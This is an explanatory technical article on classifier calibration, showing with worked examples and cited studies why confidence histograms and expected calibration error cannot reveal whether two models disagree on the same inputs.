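# Why confidence histograms and expected calibration error do not show whether two models disagree on the same inputs

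## Confidence, calibration and the two usual summaries

A neural classifier is a neural network that assigns each input, such as a photograph or a sentence, to one of a fixed list of classes. Most classifiers return a probability with each answer. People who deploy them use that probability to decide which answers to accept and which cases to pass to a human, so it matters whether the probabilities match how often the answers are right.

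Researchers usually compare classifiers' confidence and calibration using two summaries. The confidence histogram shows how often a model returned each level of confidence over a test set. Expected calibration error, or ECE, is the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. Both describe one model at a time, and neither records which input received which output. Two models can therefore have the same histogram and ECE but give different confidence, or different answers, on the same inputs.

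### From an input to a confidence

The last layer of a classifier produces a raw score, or logit, for each class. A function called softmax turns these scores into probabilities that add up to 1. It exponentiates each logit z and divides by the sum of all the exponentials:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Logits of 2, 1 and 0 for cat, dog and toad become probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, which form the model's probability vector for the input. The predicted class is the one with the largest probability, here cat, and the model's confidence is that probability, here 0.67. With K classes the confidence is at least 1/K, so a two-class model always has a confidence of at least 0.5.

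Language models can act as classifiers too. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) benchmarks AI content moderators by posing each item as a question with two options, flag or do not flag. It takes the probabilities the model gives to the two option labels, rescales them to add up to 1, and uses the larger as the confidence. *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification* (Piccolo, De Nicolò and colleagues, 2026) tests decision models, a newer kind of product that takes a question with a closed list of answers and returns a probability for each answer.

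Some commercial models don't expose probabilities, so researchers ask them to state their confidence as a number. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) had 15 language models write a probability from 0 to 100 beside each multiple-choice answer. These numbers may partly reflect the wording of the prompt, but there is still one value per input, so the same summaries apply.

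A confidence histogram divides the range from 0 to 1 into bins and counts the inputs whose confidence falls in each. In the tests by ffrench-Constant and colleagues, the stated confidence of Claude Opus 4.6 covered the whole range, while nearly all the answers from Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had a stated confidence either near 25% or between 80% and 100%. The counts alone don't show whether the answers are correct. A model with 1,000 predictions at 0.99 has the same histogram whether 990 or 10 of them are correct.

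### Calibration and its average error

The idea of calibration came from weather forecasting, before machine learning existed. *A survey on how to assess and improve predicted class probabilities* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021) reprints a table of 123 rain forecasts from 1920. Fifteen of them put the chance of rain between 40% and 49%, and rain followed eight of the fifteen, or 53%, so these forecasts were slightly too low. A single day's weather could not have shown this, because calibration is a property of groups of forecasts. Forecasts are calibrated if, among cases given probability p, the event happens a fraction p of the time.

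For classifiers, the usual reference is Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, who apply the idea to the predicted class. A model is perfectly calibrated in their sense if, for every p between 0 and 1,

P(predicted class = true class | confidence = p) = p

A finite test set rarely contains many inputs with exactly the same confidence, so evaluators bin predictions here too. A reliability diagram plots each bin's accuracy against its confidence. The points of a calibrated model lie on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence (the model is right less often than its confidence implies), and points above it indicate underconfidence. The diagram does not show how many predictions each bin holds, as Guo and colleagues note, and the histogram beside it supplies those counts.

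ECE condenses the diagram into one number. Suppose the test set has n inputs and bin m holds nₘ of them, with accuracy accₘ and mean confidence confₘ. Then

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / n) × |accₘ − confₘ|

Suppose a model makes ten predictions, five with confidence 0.9 and five with confidence 0.6. Four of the first five are correct, and three of the second five. Accuracy in the 0.9 bin is 4/5 = 0.8, so the gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.1. Accuracy in the 0.6 bin is 3/5 = 0.6, so there is no gap. Each bin holds half of the inputs, so ECE = 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.05.

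An ECE of 0 means that confidence and accuracy match in every bin, but a rather useless model can achieve this. *Understanding Model Calibration* (Pavlovic, 2025) gives the example of a classifier that always answers "cat" with confidence 0.7 on a test set where 70% of the images show cats.

The choice of bins is a convention that differs between papers. Guo and colleagues used 15 bins of equal width, and ffrench-Constant and colleagues used ten. On small samples, this choice can change ECE a lot. In a worked example by Pavlovic with nine predictions, ECE is 0.104 with five bins and 0.176 with ten bins of equal width. Two ECE values are comparable only if the binning was the same, and even then ECE has the faults of an average and is biased when the test set is small.

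### Two events that a probability can refer to

The original definition of ECE left the choice of bins open. According to *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (2019), it was also unclear how to apply ECE to more than two classes. The difficulty arises because "calibrated" can refer either to the event that the predicted class is correct or to the event that the input belongs to some class k, fixed in advance, whatever the model predicts.

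*Binary Classifier Calibration* (Naeini, Cooper and Hauskrecht, 2014) used an early version of expected calibration error for a fixed event, comparing the fraction of positive cases in each bin with the mean predicted probability of "positive". Guo and colleagues' version compares accuracy with confidence. The two versions can give different values on the same data. For 30 predictions over three classes, Silva Filho and colleagues obtained 0.187 for the event "class 1" and 0.212 for the event "the answer is right".

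A model can be perfectly calibrated for its predicted class and miscalibrated for a fixed event. For example, a spam filter might label half of all emails "spam" and the rest "not spam", always with confidence 0.8. If its "spam" labels are right 90% of the time and its "not spam" labels 70%, it is right 80% of the time overall, so its ECE for the predicted class is 0. But its probabilities for the event "this email is spam" are 0.1 too low in both groups. Emails given a spam probability of 0.8 are spam 90% of the time, and those given 0.2 are spam 30% of the time.

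Silva Filho and colleagues describe the two properties as equivalent when there are only two classes. That is true if one checks the "spam" and "not spam" answers separately, but not for the usual ECE, which puts both in the same confidence bin, where their errors cancel.

With two classes, calibration for the fixed event does at least guarantee calibration of the predicted class. With three or more, even that guarantee goes. Silva Filho and colleagues show this with 40 inputs in four groups of ten:

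| Probabilities for classes 1, 2, 3 | Inputs truly in classes 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|
| 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 | 4, 2, 4 |
| 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 | 3, 4, 3 |
| 0.4, 0.6, 0.0 | 5, 5, 0 |
| 0.3, 0.6, 0.1 | 2, 7, 1 |

Twenty inputs have a probability of 0.4 for class 1, and 3 + 5 = 8 of them, or 40%, belong to class 1. The same check succeeds for every class and every probability in the table. But the inputs with a confidence of 0.4 are those in the top two rows, where the model predicts class 3 and class 1 respectively. It is right on 4 + 3 = 7 of these 20 inputs, or 35%. The percentages differ because the first includes the third row, where class 1 has a probability of 0.4 but is not the predicted class.

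The distinction matters more when there are two models. If both give a probability that the same email is spam, one can subtract the two numbers because they refer to the same event. Two confidences may refer to different events. If one model answers "cat" with 0.9 and another answers "dog" with 0.9, the numbers are equal, but the two answers cannot both be right.

### Marginal and joint distributions

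Suppose two models classify the same four images as cat or dog:

| Image | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | cat, 0.9 | cat, 0.9 |
| 2 | cat, 0.9 | cat, 0.6 |
| 3 | dog, 0.6 | dog, 0.9 |
| 4 | dog, 0.6 | cat, 0.6 |

The marginal distribution of a model's confidence is how often each confidence value occurs in the test set, regardless of which inputs received it. A confidence histogram shows only this distribution. Model A has a confidence of 0.9 on two inputs and 0.6 on the other two. Model B has the same marginal distribution, so the two histograms are identical.

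The joint distribution gives how often each pair of outputs from the two models occurs on the same input. For confidence, the table contains four pairs, once each: (0.9, 0.9), (0.9, 0.6), (0.6, 0.9) and (0.6, 0.6). We can compute both histograms from these pairs by ignoring one model at a time, but we cannot recover the pairs from the histograms. If model B had given the same confidence as model A on all four images, the pairs would have been (0.9, 0.9) twice and (0.6, 0.6) twice, and both histograms would be unchanged.

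The models show confidence disagreement on images 2 and 3, where they choose the same class but their confidence differs by 0.3. They show label disagreement on image 4, where they predict different classes. Both have a confidence of 0.6 on that image, so comparing confidence alone would miss the disagreement. Comparing the probability of the fixed event "cat" reveals it, because model A assigns 0.4 and model B assigns 0.6.

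ECE needs one more fact about each image, namely whether the answer was right. It still comes from one model's column at a time.

### What the summaries were made for

Confidence histograms, reliability diagrams and ECE were sensible tools for their original purpose, which was to check whether each network's confidence matched its own accuracy. Guo and colleagues wanted to know whether newer networks were still calibrated, as the smaller networks of a decade before had been. They trained LeNet, a five-layer design from 1998, and a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, a set of small colour images in 100 classes. LeNet's average confidence was close to its accuracy. The ResNet was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy, and its ECE was 16.5%, against 4.9% for LeNet.

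The finding does not hold for some more recent image classifiers. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) found that ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT were underconfident on ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 classes. It too compared the models by ECE. ConvNeXt reached 86.2% accuracy with an ECE of 0.094, while the older Vision Transformer had 81.8% accuracy and an ECE of 0.038.

ECE remains the standard tool for such comparisons. A survey, *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), describes it as the most common calibration measure in deep learning. Hu's leaderboard of content moderators lists ECE values from 0.127 for OLMo-2-7B to 0.368 for Llama-3.1-8B among the ranked models. Hu warns against ranking moderators by ECE, since OLMo-2-7B had the lowest value of these but missed 54% of the harmful content.

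*Error Detection for PET/CT Radiology Reports* (2026) used both summaries to compare BERT models, which are small language models trained for the task, with the larger Gemma and Llama models. Both groups put most of their probabilities close to 0 or 1, so the spread of probabilities hardly distinguished the groups. ECE did distinguish them, because the stronger BERT models were mostly right when their probabilities were extreme, while Gemma and Llama were often wrong.

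Piccolo and colleagues used ECE to compare decision models with encoders, an older type of language model, which they had fine-tuned on labelled examples. The models classified social-media posts as joy, sadness, anger or fear. Averaged over the test sets, the three decision models had an ECE between 0.088 and 0.098, and the two encoders had 0.129 and 0.134. The researchers then applied temperature scaling, which divides all of a model's logits by one fitted number and does not change its predicted classes. After scaling, the decision model Jev had an ECE of 0.047 and the encoders had 0.047 and 0.052, and the differences were indistinguishable from zero.

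The two systems were now equal by this measure, but their answers had not changed. In GoEmotions, a set of Reddit posts, Jev labelled 306 of the 2,034 joyful posts as anger, and the fine-tuned encoder labelled 126 that way. The two systems therefore gave different answers on at least 180 of those posts.

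## How two models can match on every summary and still disagree

Jev and the fine-tuned encoder could tie on ECE despite their different answers, because ECE is calculated without identifying individual posts. The same is true of the confidence histogram and most other scores that researchers report beside it.

### What goes into the summaries

Suppose an evaluator runs one classifier on a labelled test set and lists, for each input, the model's confidence and whether its answer was right. The list might begin "0.9, right", "0.6, wrong", "0.9, right". This list is enough to compute the histogram and ECE.

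The lines do not identify the inputs, and shuffling them does not change the counts or averages. Two models whose lists contain the same lines in any order therefore have the same histogram and the same ECE, even if the line "0.6, wrong" comes from the first image for one model and the eighty-seventh for the other. A score can show this difference only if it uses the identity of the inputs.

In weather forecasting, each day is an input. Brooks and Doswell (1996), in *A Comparison of Measures-Oriented and Distributions-Oriented Approaches to Forecast Verification*, note that a table of one forecaster's forecasts against the observed weather contains everything relevant to the forecasts' quality that does not depend on time. But without the dates, nobody can match two forecasters' tables day by day.

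A table of both forecasters' forecasts and the observed weather is much larger than a table for one forecaster. If forecasts and observations can each take 11 values, one forecaster's table has 11 × 11 − 1 = 120 free entries (the shares add up to 1, so the others determine the last one). The table for two forecasters has 11 × 11 × 11 − 1 = 1,330. Brooks and Doswell had only 590 forecasts from each system, and they evaluated each system separately to keep the problem small.

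With ten confidence bins and answers marked right or wrong, each classifier's list has 19 free numbers, so two classifiers have 38. The joint distribution of their confidence and correctness has 20 × 20 − 1 = 399, so the two lists leave 361 undetermined. A paired comparison does not have to estimate all of these. For example, the average difference in confidence is a single number.

### The photo-and-sketch example

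Two models classify 200 pictures as cat or dog. Half of the pictures are photos and half are sketches. Model A is confident on the photos and unsure about the sketches, and model B is the reverse. Each is right exactly as often as its confidence implies:

| Pictures | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 100 photos | confidence 0.9, 90 right | confidence 0.6, 60 right |
| 100 sketches | confidence 0.6, 60 right | confidence 0.9, 90 right |

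Each model classifies 150 of the 200 pictures correctly, an accuracy of 0.75. Each assigns a confidence of 0.9 to 100 pictures and 0.6 to the other 100, so their confidence histograms are identical. Both models have an ECE of 0, but their confidence differs by 0.3 on every picture.

The two models also give different answers. On the photos, model A makes 10 errors and model B makes 40. If B also gets every photo wrong that A does, only B is wrong on 30 photos. If they share no errors, exactly one model is wrong on 50. With only two classes, the models' labels differ exactly when one model is right and the other is wrong. The same figures hold for the sketches with the models swapped, so the flip rate over the whole test set is between 30% and 50%.

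This would matter to someone who accepts answers with a confidence of at least 0.8 and sends the rest to a person. With either model, they would accept 100 answers, 90 of them correct. Model A's accepted answers are all for photos and model B's are all for sketches, so they share no pictures. If users later send only photos, model A will be right 90% of the time and model B 60%.

Other common scores do not separate the models either. The Brier score, applied to correctness, is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. At a confidence of 0.9 the average is 0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.09, and at 0.6 it is 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24. Each model has half of its pictures at each level, so both score 0.165. Log loss on correctness takes the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. It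 averages 0.325 at 0.9 and 0.673 at 0.6, so both models score 0.499.

Error-detection AUROC measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. For each model, 60% of right answers have a confidence of 0.9 and 40% have 0.6, while 20% of wrong answers have 0.9 and 80% have 0.6. The right answer has higher confidence with probability 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, and the two tie with probability 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.44. Both models therefore have an AUROC of 0.48 + 0.44/2 = 0.70.

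Checking calibration for a fixed event, such as "this picture shows a cat", may not reveal the disagreement. Suppose cats make up half of the photos and half of the sketches, and each model is right equally often on cats and dogs. Both models are then also calibrated for "cat". The two models' probabilities for "cat" have the same distribution as each other among the true cats, and also among the true dogs.

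*Models in the Same Family are NOT Trust-Equivalent* (2025) compares language models of different sizes by their confidence distributions, reliability diagrams, ECE, Brier score and maximum calibration error, which is the largest gap in any bin. On one task, the models with 7 and 13 billion parameters had identical Brier scores, although the smaller one's ECE was 18% lower. The paper warns against relying on any single metric, which is good advice for judging each model. But adding more scores of this kind does not show whether two models disagree on the same inputs, and models A and B tie on all the measures listed here.

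*One Model, Two Precisions* (2026) tests how well a small language model's errors can be predicted from its confidence and from the disagreement between copies stored at different numerical precision. Among questions of middling confidence, this disagreement detected errors with an AUROC of 0.580, against 0.551 for the model's own uncertainty. As a control, the researchers shuffled the disagreement values across questions, which kept the distribution of the values and removed only their pairing with the questions. Adding the shuffled values to the confidence data improved the predictions by 0.000.

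### How far two histograms limit the difference in confidence

Two fixed histograms are usually compatible with infinitely many joint distributions, as Puccetti and Wang (2015) explain in *Extremal Dependence Concepts*. The histograms still determine a lower and an upper limit on the average difference in confidence.

Choose a threshold t. Let F(t) be the share of inputs on which model A's confidence is at most t, G(t) the same share for model B, and H(t) the share on which both are at most t. The threshold lies between the two confidences on a share F(t) + G(t) − 2H(t) of the inputs. On any one input, the gap between confidences x and y is the length of the stretch of thresholds lying between them. Adding up over all thresholds therefore gives the average gap:

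mean of |x − y| = ∫ [F(t) + G(t) − 2H(t)] dt

F and G come from the histograms, apart from some rounding due to the bins, and only H depends on the pairing. H(t) cannot be larger than the smaller of F(t) and G(t). It also has a minimum. If 70% of model A's confidences and 60% of model B's are below the threshold, the two groups must share at least 30% of the inputs. In general H(t) is at least F(t) + G(t) − 1, and never below 0. Putting in the largest and smallest possible H gives

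∫ |F(t) − G(t)| dt ≤ mean of |x − y| ≤ ∫ (1 − |F(t) + G(t) − 1|) dt

The average gap reaches the lower limit when both models rank the inputs in the same order by confidence, so that A's most confident input is also B's. *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners* (2025) describes this as matching equal quantile levels. The gap reaches the upper limit when one ranking is the reverse of the other. Puccetti and Wang trace results of this kind to a 1934 book by Hardy, Littlewood and Pólya, who proved that multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding the products gives the largest total when both lists are sorted in the same order.

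The lower limit is called the Wasserstein-1 distance, and Chewi, Niles-Weed and Rigollet prove its formula in *Statistical Optimal Transport* (2024). Gaspard Monge began the study of optimal transport in 1781 by asking how to move a pile of sand into a ditch with the least effort. If one histogram is the pile and the other is the ditch, the Wasserstein-1 distance is the smallest average distance the grains must move.

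Suppose both models' confidences are spread evenly between 0.5 and 1. The histograms are identical, so the smallest possible average gap is 0. If the models rank the inputs in opposite orders, an input that gets confidence x from one model gets 1.5 − x from the other. The gap is then 0.5 at the two ends of the range and 0 in the middle, averaging 0.25. Models with matching histograms can therefore have any average gap from 0 to 0.25. If their confidences were unrelated, the average gap would be about 0.17. In the photo-and-sketch example, the average gap can be anywhere from 0 to 0.3, and models A and B have the maximum.

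Someone who takes two matching histograms as a sign of agreement is in effect assuming the pairing with the smallest gap. Chewi and colleagues describe a similar assumption in single-cell genomics, where biologists cannot measure the same cell twice because sequencing usually destroys it. They may infer the missing pairs by assuming that the cells changed as little as possible overall between the two measurements. People who compare classifiers don't need such an assumption, because they can run both models on the same inputs.

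### The part of the difference that needs pairing

For squared differences, one can separate what the histograms determine from what they leave open. Let μ₁ and μ₂ be the two models' mean confidences, σ₁ and σ₂ the standard deviations of their confidences over the test set, and ρ the correlation between them across inputs. Then

mean of (x − y)² = (μ₁ − μ₂)² + (σ₁ − σ₂)² + 2σ₁σ₂(1 − ρ)

This follows because a quantity's mean square is its variance plus the square of its mean. The mean of x − y is μ₁ − μ₂, and its variance is σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂. Writing σ₁² + σ₂² as (σ₁ − σ₂)² + 2σ₁σ₂ gives the formula.

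The first two terms compare averages and spreads, which the evaluator can compute for each model separately. Only the last term contains the correlation, so the evaluator needs paired confidences only for that term. Models A and B both have a mean of 0.75 and a standard deviation of 0.15, so the first two terms are 0. The correlation is −1, so the last term is 2 × 0.15² × 2 = 0.09, the square of 0.3.

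*Breaking the Correlation Plateau* (Yan, Miao and colleagues, 2026) applies the same identity to a model's predictions and the true values to explain why, during training, the squared error of some networks keeps falling long after the correlation with the true values has stopped improving. The mean and spread of the predictions keep approaching those of the true values, which reduces the error without improving the match from one input to the next. Two classifiers' confidences can likewise become closer in mean and spread without matching any better on individual inputs.

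For confidences spread evenly between 0.5 and 1, the standard deviation is 0.144. The typical difference (the square root of the mean squared difference) then depends on the correlation alone:

| Correlation between the models' confidences | Typical difference on the same input |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.065 |
| 0.5 | 0.144 |
| 0 | 0.204 |
| −1 | 0.289 |

If two models' matching histograms are lopsided, their confidences on the same inputs can't differ as much on average. Suppose both models have a confidence of 0.99 on 90% of the inputs and 0.6 on the remaining 10%. The average gap is largest when the models have low confidence on entirely different inputs. Their confidences then differ by 0.39 on 20% of the test set, which gives an average gap of only 0.078, and the correlation is about −0.11, its lowest possible value. Matching histograms therefore rule out a large average difference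 in confidence when both models are highly confident on almost all inputs. The models can still disagree on labels, because they can give different answers with the same confidence.

### The same limits for right and wrong answers

Accuracy limits the overlap between two models' right answers by the same reasoning. Suppose both models have accuracy a, and both are right on a share p of the inputs. Each model is then right alone on a share a − p, so p cannot exceed a. The share on which both are wrong is 1 − 2a + p, and since this cannot be negative, p is at least 2a − 1. Rababah, Qamar and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Equivalency*, prove that p can lie anywhere between max(0, 2a − 1) and a:

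| Accuracy of each model | Both right | Exactly one right, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20% to 60% | 80% |
| 75% | 50% to 75% | 50% |
| 90% | 80% to 90% | 20% |
| 95% | 90% to 95% | 10% |

Rababah and colleagues studied quantization, which stores a model's weights at lower precision to save memory. In their hypothetical example, quantization could change 15% of a model's answers from right to wrong and another 15% from wrong to right, and its accuracy would stay at 75%. They also found that Vicuna-7B and a quantized copy were each right on 52% of the questions but both right on only 29.4%.

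With more than two classes, the overlap in right answers does not capture all label disagreement, because two models that are right on exactly the same 60% of inputs may give different wrong answers on the other 40%.

If two models have different accuracies a and b, the fraction of inputs that both get right is at least a + b − 1 (or 0, if that is negative) and at most the smaller of a and b. When the accuracies are far apart, there must therefore be many inputs that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) discusses this for error consistency, a measure of how far two classifiers are right and wrong on the same inputs beyond what their accuracies would produce by chance. Error consistency cannot be high when the accuracies are far apart. Equal accuracies make complete consistency possible but do not guarantee it.

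*Beyond accuracy* (2020) used error consistency to compare neural networks with people and found no general relationship between error consistency and accuracy. The two measures were uncorrelated in two comparisons, positively correlated in a third and negatively correlated in a fourth.

### Near ties and realistic models

The photo-and-sketch example may seem contrived, because two separately trained networks will hardly ever have identical histograms, and it would be unusual for one to have high confidence on exactly the inputs where the other has low confidence.

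Two models can disagree almost as much when their summaries differ slightly. Suppose model B has a confidence of 0.61 on the photos and 0.88 on the sketches, and is right on 61 of the photos and 88 of the sketches. Its accuracy is 0.745, against 0.75 for model A. Its ECE is still 0, and its histogram is almost the same as A's. Judging by the histograms alone, the average gap in confidence could be as small as 0.015. The real gap is 0.285, slightly less than the 0.3 in the original example. If one model's confidences move by 0.01 on average, the average gap between the models changes by at most 0.01, so small differences between the histograms barely lower the largest possible gap.

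The objection is stronger against the reversed ranking. Blurred photographs and ambiguous sentences are likely to be hard for most networks, so the confidences of two good models are likely to be positively correlated. But that correlation is a property of the joint distribution, which the histograms don't show. It would also have to be very high for the models to be interchangeable. With evenly spread confidences, even a correlation of 0.9 leaves a typical difference of 0.065, enough to put the two models' confidences on opposite sides of a threshold for many inputs.

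In Brooks and Doswell's data, two automated systems that forecast the daily high temperature in Oklahoma City had nearly equal errors. Their average errors were 3.35 and 3.38 degrees Fahrenheit, and their root-mean-square errors were 4.48 and 4.37 degrees. These figures alone are consistent with the two systems issuing almost the same forecast every day.

The paper also scores a third forecast, the average of the two, which had a root-mean-square error of 4.04 degrees. This makes it possible to work out how far apart the original forecasts were. If their errors on some day are e₁ and e₂, and m is the error of the average forecast, then

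(e₁ − e₂)² = 2e₁² + 2e₂² − 4m²

Averaged over all days, the right-hand side is 2 × 4.48² + 2 × 4.37² − 4 × 4.04², or about 13. The two forecasts for the same day therefore typically differed by about 3.6 degrees, not much less than the typical error of either system. Calculating this difference requires not only the two systems' scores but also the third score, which Brooks and Doswell obtained by combining the forecasts day by day before scoring them.

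### What different histograms prove

If two models have different confidence histograms on the same inputs, their confidence must differ on some of those inputs, because identical confidence on every input would produce identical histograms. The histograms also give a minimum for the share of inputs that the two models place in different bins. If model A has 40% of the inputs in its top bin and model B has 25%, then at least 15% of the inputs are in A's top bin but not in B's. Over all bins, the minimum is half the sum of the absolute differences between the bin shares, which is the total variation distance between the histograms.

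The Wasserstein-1 distance between two models' confidence distributions is the smallest possible average gap between their confidences on the same inputs. If one model's confidences on four inputs are 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, and the other's are 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0 in an unknown order, the average gap is at least 0.1 and can be as large as 0.2 if the models rank the inputs in opposite orders.

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had very different histograms in the tests by ffrench-Constant and colleagues. We can tell from this alone, without comparing paired answers, that the two models stated different confidences on some of the same questions. Similarly, if two models have different ECE values computed with the same bins, they must differ on at least one input, in confidence or in whether the answer is right.

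A difference in confidence histograms or expected calibration error doesn't prove that two models give different answers. For example, temperature scaling doesn't change the predicted classes, so Jev's histograms before and after scaling would differ, but the flip rate would be 0.

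## What the averaging inside calibration error discards

Besides the identity of the inputs, ECE discards information about a model by taking the absolute value of each gap, averaging over all the inputs in a bin, and using only the probability of the predicted class. Researchers have proposed fixes for all three steps. These fixes describe a single model better, but most do not help determine whether two models disagree.

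### Direction

Suppose two models are both right on 80% of a test set. One always has a confidence of 0.85 and the other always has 0.75. Both have an ECE of 0.05, although the first is overconfident and the second is underconfident. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) explains that temperature scaling should raise the temperature for an overconfident model and lower it for an underconfident one.

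The usual fix is to report the signed gap, mean confidence minus accuracy, which here is +0.05 for one model and −0.05 for the other. The confidence histogram also shows the difference, because it gives the mean confidence to within rounding. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) added the signed gap to their tests of 11 language models because ECE does not show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident. The models' stated confidence averaged 88% and their accuracy 79%, so they were overconfident by 9 percentage points.

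The signed gap is also the weighted average of the signed gaps in the bins. ECE averages the same gaps without their signs, so it is never smaller than the size of the signed gap. The two are equal when the gaps in all bins have the same sign, and the choice of bins then makes no difference. *Laya as a Typed Probabilistic Assessor* (2026) found this in the decision model Laya, whose ECE was 0.214 with 10, 15 or 20 bins of equal width and also with bins holding equal numbers of inputs. Laya was underconfident in every bin, with a mean confidence of 0.553 and an accuracy of 0.767, but its documentation had given almost the same ECE in a comparison that read as a warning about overconfidence.

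When a model errs in both directions, it is more informative to split the error into an overconfident and an underconfident part. Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *V-ECE*, prove that for two classes the parts add up exactly to the calibration error. The same is true of binned ECE. The signed gap is the overconfident part minus the underconfident part, so

overconfident part = (ECE + signed gap) / 2

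Two models tested by Michael and colleagues had similar ECEs but different mixes of overconfidence and underconfidence. The models guessed the age at which a person would die and stated the probability that the guess was within a given number of years. DeepSeek-R1 had an ECE of 0.031, and OpenAI's o3 had an ECE of 0.029. DeepSeek-R1's signed gap was +0.028, so nearly all of its calibration error was overconfidence. o3's signed gap was −0.001 because its overconfidence (about 0.014) and underconfidence (about 0.015) almost cancelled out.

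### Inputs that share a bin

ECE averages confidence and accuracy within each bin before taking the absolute difference, so overconfidence on some inputs can cancel underconfidence on others. Suppose a model has a confidence of 0.81 on 100 inputs and gets 90 right, and a confidence of 0.89 on another 100 and gets 80 right. In a bin from 0.8 to 0.9, the mean confidence and the accuracy are both 0.85, so the bin adds nothing to ECE. *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* warns that this makes it hard to tell whether a lower ECE reflects better calibration or more cancellation. Narrower bins would separate the two groups, but each bin would have fewer inputs and therefore noisier estimates.

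No choice of bins can separate inputs that have exactly the same confidence. Suppose a model has a confidence of 0.8 on 200 inputs, and it gets all of the first 100 right and 60 of the other 100. Its accuracy is 160 out of 200, or 80%, so it is perfectly calibrated on these inputs. But its confidence is 0.2 too low for the first 100 and 0.2 too high for the rest.

The grouping loss measures this kind of variation. It comes from a decomposition of proper scoring rules, which Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond calibration*, used to build an estimator for neural networks:

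expected score = calibration loss + grouping loss + irreducible loss

For the Brier score, the calibration loss is the mean squared gap between each confidence level and the accuracy at that level. The grouping loss is the variance of the true probability of being right among inputs with the same confidence, averaged over the test set. The irreducible loss is what would remain if the model's confidence matched the true probability for every input. In the example, the calibration loss is 0 and the grouping loss is 0.2² = 0.04. The irreducible loss is 0 for the inputs the model always gets right and 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 for the others, which averages 0.12. The Brier score is therefore 0.16, and a quarter of it is grouping loss, which ECE cannot detect.

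Nobody knows the true probability for a single photograph, so the grouping loss can't be calculated directly. Perez-Lebel and colleagues instead split the inputs in each confidence bin into regions and compared the accuracy of the regions. The variance between regions cannot exceed the total variance, so this gives a lower bound on the grouping loss. They trained a decision tree on half of the data to choose the regions from the output of the network's second-to-last layer, then measured accuracy on the other half. They also subtracted the variation due to chance and to the width of the bins.

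They tested 15 vision networks trained on ImageNet. Most had substantial grouping loss on ImageNet-R, a set of 30,000 paintings, toys, tattoos and other renditions of ImageNet classes. One of them, ConvNeXt Tiny, was well calibrated after a standard correction but was still strongly overconfident in one region and underconfident in the other. Such corrections replace every confidence of 0.8 with the same new number, so they cannot separate inputs that share a confidence. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, they found little or no grouping loss. They saw a similar pattern in BART, a language model they fine-tuned to recognise five question topics, with grouping loss on five unfamiliar topics but no evidence of it on the familiar ones. The method gives only a lower bound, so it cannot rule out grouping loss on the familiar topics.

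Chen, Perez-Lebel and colleagues (2024), in *Reconfidencing LLM Uncertainty from the Grouping Loss Perspective*, found the same problem in a language model's factual answers. They asked Mistral-7B for the birth dates of 5,000 people and derived its confidence from how consistently it answered. The reliability diagram was close to the diagonal, but when they split the people by nationality, calibration was satisfactory for Americans and French people and very poor for almost all Indian and Chinese people. The estimated grouping loss for this task was only 0.002, so even this measure can be small on average when some groups are poorly calibrated. Recalibrating each group separately improved both the Brier score and the grouping loss.

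In *Variable-Based Calibration for Machine Learning Classifiers*, Kelly and Smyth sort the inputs by a feature that the evaluator chooses, such as a patient's age, instead of by confidence. They then compare mean confidence with accuracy at each value of the feature. The average absolute gap is the variable-based calibration error (VECE). If the 200 inputs in the example were 100 younger patients, all classified correctly, and 100 older ones, the VECE for age would be 0.2 even though ECE was 0.

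Kelly and Smyth found smaller but still marked differences in real data. They trained a neural network to predict from census records whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The network was initially overconfident at every age and confidence level, and ECE and VECE were both 20.67%. A standard correction reduced ECE to 1.65% but left VECE for age at 9.59%. When they fitted separate corrections for different age ranges, VECE fell to 2.11% and ECE barely changed, at 1.64%.

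VECE does not replace ECE, because overconfidence and underconfidence can also cancel out among inputs with the same value of the feature. With two classes, either measure can be 0 while the other is 0.25, and with many classes the difference can approach 0.5.

### Pooling different groups

Errors can also cancel when an evaluator combines results from different models, classes or types of question. In *Evaluating Persistent Calibration Under Evolving Model Knowledge*, Wang, Hofweber and colleagues (2026) describe a case with two checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different stages of training. One has an accuracy of 50% and the other 70%, and both always have a confidence of 0.6. Pooling equal numbers of answers from each gives an accuracy of 60% and an ECE of 0, even though each checkpoint has an ECE of 0.1 on its own. Wang and colleagues therefore calculate ECE separately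 for each checkpoint and average the results.

The researchers had to avoid a similar problem in their main test, which used only questions that exactly one of two checkpoints answered correctly. If both checkpoints' answers are pooled, half are correct by construction. A method that gives every answer a confidence of 0.5 would then have an ECE of 0, even if one checkpoint were right on 40% of the questions and the other on 60%. The researchers therefore used the answers of only one checkpoint in each pair, which would give an ECE of 0.1 in this example.

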